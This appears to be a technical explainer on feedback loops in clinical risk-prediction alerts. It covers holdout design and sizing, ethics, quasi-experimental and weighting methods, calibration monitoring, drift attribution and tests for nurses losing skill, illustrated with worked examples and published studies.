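The hospital can learn more from the same patients by comparing only those whose risk passed the threshold, since the program stores scores for both groups. Suppose 30% of patients pass it, 36% of those would deteriorate without a warning, and the alert helps nobody else. The benefit among them is then about 6.7 percentage points, and the comparison takes 14 months instead of 22.

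The holdout group also provides a small amount of clean training data. It has about 144 deteriorations a year, which is probably too few to train a model with dozens of inputs from scratch. That should be enough to check the calibration of a model trained on older records and correct the overall level of its predictions.

### How large the group should be

A small holdout group produces a poor update that everyone then has to use, while a large one leaves many people without the system. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, turn this trade-off into a formula. If N is the number of people in the holdout group plus those who later use the updated model, and n is the size of the group, the total cost is

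ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

k₁ is the average cost for a person without the system, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out cases. More training data lowers k₂, but by less and less. If a good enough model also beats having no model, the held-out set has a single best size.

For the ward alert, count each deterioration as 1. Then k₁ is 0.12, and suppose k₂(n) = 0.10 + 5/n. With N = 24,000, the best holdout size is √(5 × 24,000/0.02), or about 2,450 patients, twice what the 5% holdout collects in a year. Quadrupling the number of patients only doubles the best holdout size, so the share held out falls from about 10% to 5%. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule, and a network of hospitals that shares one model can hold out a much smaller share of its patients than a single hospital.

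Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors can lower the risk with aspirin but don't give it to everyone because it carries a slight risk. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N was about 400,000. The best holdout group had 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the total.

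A more flexible way of estimating the best size gave 13,313 women, but the expected number of cases over five years hardly differed (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because expected cases can rise faster when the group is too small. By their figures, the holdout would cause roughly 17 to 32 additional cases over the five years. The original data weren't public, so they combined published rates with synthetic patients. Their numbers therefore illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for maternity care.

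Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that the total cost of the best holdout strategy grows more slowly than the population N, in proportion to N^(2/3). The total cost of never updating, or of retraining as if the score had no effect, grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the underlying risk keeps drifting gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better care. The claim that no other method can match a holdout also assumes that nobody can recover the untreated risk without one. They defend this assumption by noting that hospitals rarely know how far a score influenced a particular decision. That is true of most wards, but the theorems describe large populations, so a small hospital could still do better by never updating its model.

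### When withholding is ethical

A holdout is easiest to defend while doctors are unsure whether the alert helps, because nobody is then knowingly giving a patient worse care. It is also easier to defend where ordinary care already catches most cases or a missed case does little harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay as an example.

They go further and argue that refusing a holdout can be the less ethical choice, because it exposes the whole population to inaccurate scores. This is sound as an argument about total benefit across patients. But the 24 patients who deteriorate gain nothing from a better model next year, and once the holdout has shown a clear benefit, the hospital can no longer use uncertainty to justify it. The hospital could then run the group only for the last few months before each yearly update. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use a similar schedule, which also keeps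 the training data fresh. As a further safeguard, the hospital could show the warning whenever a patient's risk passes, say, 60%, though the group would then provide no evidence about the sickest patients.

If the holdout counts as research, patients would ordinarily have to consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. US federal research rules allow a waiver if, among other conditions, the study carries no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. A holdout that the hospital expects to cause 24 deteriorations a year is hard to describe as minimal risk. The holdout might qualify in the first year, when the benefit is unknown, but not in the third. Calling it "quality improvement" may change which rules apply, but not the risk. Nurses also need to know if the hospital is recording their judgements, and managers shouldn't use those records to discipline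 them.

The committee should see the planned size, the end date and a rule for stopping early. Someone outside the team that built the alert should check the results against that rule.

### Varying the output

The program can also withhold a few percent of warnings, chosen at random as each one comes due. This spreads the withheld warnings across patients, so no patient goes without the alert for a whole stay. However, if the next warning appears an hour later, the comparison measures the effect of a delay. Random withholding works better for short, separate decisions such as code suggestions.

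Changing an output slightly disrupts users less than withholding it. For the program whose time forecasts slow people down, a forecast of f minutes leads to 10 + 0.5f minutes of work. If the program shows a forecast of 14 minutes to a random half of users and 16 to the rest, the two groups take 17 and 18 minutes on average. Each additional minute in the forecast adds half a minute of work, and this slope is the sensitivity ε from the theory of performative prediction. Extending the line to a forecast of zero gives the unaided time of 10 minutes, if people's response stays linear that far from the forecasts they saw.

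On the ward, the program could draw each patient's threshold at random between 18% and 22%. Only patients with risks in that range could gain or lose a warning. The change plan would have to allow this, since it currently fixes the threshold at 20%.

If the hospital can't withhold any warnings at random, it can compare patients just below the warning threshold with patients just above it. With a threshold of 20%, a patient with a risk of 19.9% is much like one with 20.1%, but only the second triggers a warning. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Updates complicate the comparison because each version learns from earlier patients, so one patient's treatment can affect a later patient's score.

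*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating the score each patient would have received under the other versions of the risk model and the other thresholds, then comparing patients whose whole set of scores is similar. In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease prevention programme and moved the threshold after every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7.

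The result is encouraging, but the patients' behaviour was simulated, and the design measures the effect of warnings only near the threshold. It could show whether warnings help patients with a risk of about 20%, but not those at 60%. The design also requires the hospital to keep every old version working.

### Judgements before the output, and relabelling afterwards

When the system learns from operators' responses, the hospital can ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the output. Suppose nurses do this for 80 false warnings. They first judge 60 of the patients to be well, but accept the warning for 45 of those 60 after seeing it. Training on acceptances would label 65 of the 80 false warnings as correct, while training on the first judgements would label only 20 as correct. The difference also measures how much nurses defer to the alert.

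However, if the question appears only when a warning is coming, it reveals that one is coming, so the program should also ask about randomly chosen patients who have no warning. To limit interruptions, it could ask in a tenth of cases and skip the question in emergencies.

A judgement the operator makes before seeing the system's current output is still influenced by what they have learned from earlier outputs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports a field comparison of an LLM tool that checks clinicians' decisions at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert, the most serious kind, fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The researchers conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors before the tool pointed them out. Penda, the company that runs the clinics, was also adjusting the tool early in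 the study, which may explain part of the fall.

That study is useful recent field evidence, although the tool did not retrain on the clinicians' responses and the comparison was not a holdout for retraining. It covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

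Relabelling can correct records in which operators copied the system. In the X-ray example, reviewers who usually followed the model recorded fractures in 29% of images when the true share was 20%. If specialists reread 400 randomly chosen images without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's, their estimate of the true share would have a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the 9-point excess would be obvious. The engineers can then train on the new labels or use them to estimate how many of the old ones are wrong.

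The second reader has to be independent of the system. When LLMs rated the Nairobi visits, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The tool ran on GPT-4o, from the same company, so the two models may share some preferences, though GPT-4.1 may also have detected errors that the physicians missed.

Relabelling works when the stored case still shows the correct answer. A specialist can relabel an X-ray because the fracture is still visible, but can't tell from a treated patient's record what would have happened without treatment.

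### Weighting the logged data

If the hospital can't randomise anything, it can try to estimate from its logs how patients would have fared without treatment. For each patient, the program should record the inputs, the program version, the score, whether and when a nurse saw a warning, how she responded and what treatment followed. Engineers can then use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble those doctors usually treat.

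Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients are at high risk and 600 are at low risk. Without early treatment, 30% of the high-risk patients and 5% of the low-risk ones would deteriorate, which is 15% overall. Doctors give early treatment to 75% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones.

| Group | Left untreated | Deteriorate | Chance of being left untreated | Weight | Weighted deteriorations |
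|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 30 | 0.25 | 4 | 120 |
| Low risk | 540 | 27 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 30 |

The raw rate among untreated patients is 57 out of 640, or 8.9%, because most of them were at low risk. The weighted total is 150 out of 1,000, which gives the correct 15%. In general, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

where the sum covers the untreated patients and pᵢ is the chance that a patient like i goes untreated. To retrain the model, engineers can multiply each untreated patient's loss by the same weight, 1/pᵢ.

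The method fails if doctors always treat a particular kind of patient. If they treat all 400 high-risk patients, no weight can replace the missing untreated outcomes, and the weighted total falls to 30, or 3%. If they treat 99%, only four high-risk patients remain untreated and each counts for a hundred, so a single deterioration among them moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. Statisticians use the term "positivity" for the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of being left untreated. An accurate alert makes this requirement harder to meet because doctors follow it more consistently.

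The logs must also record why doctors treated some patients and not others. Suppose doctors leave the 100 high-risk patients untreated because they look well, and only 15% of them deteriorate. The weighted estimate is then 9%, and no one can tell from the data that it is wrong. A random holdout avoids both problems because the hospital sets the probabilities itself.

### Monitoring the patients whom doctors leave untreated

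Monitoring can work under weaker conditions than weighting, because the hospital only needs to detect that the alert has got worse. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) track only untreated patients and check whether a given score still goes with the same rate of deterioration. Their method is a type of CUSUM, which adds up the gaps between observed and expected results. If the model expects 27 deteriorations a month among untreated patients and the hospital observes 33, 35 and 34, the total excess grows from 6 to 14 to 21, and an alarm goes off when that total passes a limit.

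The method is valid under either of two assumptions. The first, which weighting also requires, is that the records explain who gets treated. The second allows doctors to use information outside the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if untreated patients always do 3 points better than similar patients would on average, a rise in their rate is still real.

In the simulations, heavy trust in the model delayed the alarm when risk rose most among the patients with the highest scores, because doctors treated nearly all of them and few were left to monitor. Retraining also delayed alarms, adding 80 patients to the median delay after a large shift. After a small shift, the alarm went off in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already corrected the model. A late alarm is harmless if the model has been fully corrected, but not if the update only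 partly repaired it.

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to past records for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for the locked version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. They stress that monitoring and updating must use separate data. A hospital with 1,200 held-out patients would therefore have to divide them between monitoring and updating.

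Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, asked whether randomised data would speed up detection. They simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, where doctors can respond by arranging an early follow-up appointment. They tested three criteria, each with randomised appointments and with doctors' own choices:

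- the model's positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average
- they are right often enough in each predefined group of patients
- the predicted risks aren't too extreme for any group

A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a decline when risk changed for everyone, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fast partly because successful follow-up had already made the model's positive predictions look wrong. Of the methods that adjusted for treatment, the check for overly extreme risk estimates was consistently the most likely to detect a decline.

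Randomisation sped up detection when outcomes changed among patients with an appointment, the less common choice, but slowed it when they changed among patients without one. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme risks on ordinary, unrandomised data is a reasonable strategy for this model. That seems right if the records contain every reason for doctors' choices, as they did in the simulation. On a real ward, the main advantage of randomisation is that the hospital doesn't have to assume this.

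### Retraining only on uninfluenced data

To keep every influenced record out of training, the hospital could drop all patients who triggered a warning, but this would remove the cases most useful for training the alert. In the holdout example, 240 of 2,000 patients would deteriorate without the alert, and 216 of those 240 have risks above the threshold, so only 24 would remain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise warn that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a true holdout group.

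Records from before the release are unaffected by the alert and include high-risk patients, but they become outdated. During the rollout, wards that don't yet have the alert can supply newer records. A sensible compromise is to train on the older records and then use the holdout group to correct the calibration. These precautions matter less for an alert like CHARTwatch, which changes few outcomes.

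### Separating outside drift from the alert's own influence

A holdout group also helps explain a change in outcomes, because outside drift affects patients with and without the alert, while the alert should directly affect only those with it.

| Deterioration without the alert | Deterioration with the alert | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, then 15% | 10%, then 13% | Outside drift, such as sicker patients |
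| 12%, then 12% | 10%, then 11.5% | The alert helps less, perhaps because nurses ignore it |
| 12%, then 12% | 10%, then 8% | The alert helps more, so ordinary records understate the untreated risk even further |
| 12%, then 10.5% | 10%, then 10% | Nurses apply what they learned from the alert to held-out patients, or general care improved while the alert became less useful |

Without the first column, the hospital could not tell a sicker population from a failing alert. Fosset and colleagues make the same point about tracking patients' outcomes after a tool is released. Tracking can show that a benefit seems to have faded, but it can't show that the tool is responsible without a comparison group. They add that a model can stay accurate but stop helping if clinicians change their routines and no longer act on its alerts.

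The comparison assumes that outside changes add the same number of percentage points to both groups' rates. If sicker patients raise every risk by a quarter, the rate goes from 12% to 15% without the alert and from 10% to 12.5% with it. The gap widens from 2 points to 2.5, although the alert still prevents one deterioration in six, so the hospital should look at ratios as well as differences.

A holdout is also slow to reveal changes. With a 5% holdout, the year-to-year change in the gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the complete loss of a 2-point benefit would probably go undetected. Faster measures, such as the time until a doctor sees the patient, can give an earlier hint.

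Spillover between the groups makes the comparison misleading. Suppose nurses learn early signs from the alert and look for them in held-out patients, who then get half the benefit. Their deterioration rate falls to 11%, and the alert appears to prevent 1 deterioration per hundred patients instead of 2. A model that trains on these patients will also underestimate the risk without the alert. The opposite can happen if nurses take silence to mean that a patient is safe. To prevent this, the screen should show that the alert is off for that patient.

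Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving held-out patients their own staff where this is ethical. Holding out whole wards comes close to that but, like any randomisation by ward, needs more patients. The hospital can look for spillover by comparing held-out patients on wards that use the alert with similar patients on wards that have never had it.

Some services can test directly whether their own predictions are causing drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that divides cases into groups by the value of one input, assigns each group a single prediction regardless of what a model would predict, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a certain kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because drift from outside causes would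 not be expected to follow the schedule of swaps.

The method detected strong effects well but often missed weak ones when the swaps came too quickly. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the test's nominal rate was 1%. All the feedback effects were artificial. A video site could try the method on a small share of its recommendations, but a hospital can't give patients arbitrary risk scores.

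Even a perfect comparison only separates the alert's influence from everything else. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so investigators reweight the data, but this hardly helps because the cause is different monitoring equipment. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. So if both of the ward alert's groups change together, engineers should check devices, definitions and admission rules before they retrain.

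### Checking what operators can do unaided

The holdout group can also show whether nurses are losing skill. If nurses called a doctor in time for 70% of the held-out patients who deteriorated in the first year but only 60% in the third, they may have come to depend on the alert. Sicker patients or fewer staff could also cause this decline.

A test on stored cases rules out those explanations. Before the release, each nurse assesses perhaps 40 old records without the alert, and every six months she assesses a new set of similar difficulty. This puts no patient at risk, but nurses may try harder in a test than on a night shift. The hospital could therefore add an occasional shift without the alert, while a second nurse watches the warnings hidden from the first and is ready to step in.

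Repeating the unaided test soon afterwards helps distinguish lost skill from a lapse of attention, which the Polish colonoscopy study couldn't do. If nurses do badly in the first session and normally in the second, their attention probably lapsed without the familiar prompts. If they stay below their original level, they need training, and the engineers should give the nurses' corrections less weight until they improve.

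### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit is uncertain, or care without the system is acceptable | Randomised holdout group | Operators don't carry lessons from the system over to held-out cases | Some people go without a useful output |
| The system makes many short, separate decisions | Withhold or vary a few percent of outputs at random | One output doesn't affect the next case | Slightly worse service |
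| Nobody above the threshold may lose a warning | Compare cases just above and just below it | Cases on either side are alike | No evidence about the highest risks |
| Operators may be copying the output | Record their judgement first, in a random sample of cases | Earlier outputs haven't already changed their judgement | Time and interruptions |
| The stored case still shows the truth | Have independent specialists relabel a random sample | Nothing in the case reveals the system's answer | Specialists' time |
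| Randomisation is impossible, but similar patients get different treatment | Log everything and weight the data | The records contain the reasons for treatment | Very uncertain results where nearly everyone gets the same treatment |
| Doctors treat every high-risk patient, and withholding is unacceptable | Lock the model, or retrain only on records from before the release | Older records still describe today's patients | Accuracy declines as conditions change |
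| Operators may be losing skill | Test them regularly without the system | The test resembles real work | Staff time, and some risk on unaided shifts |
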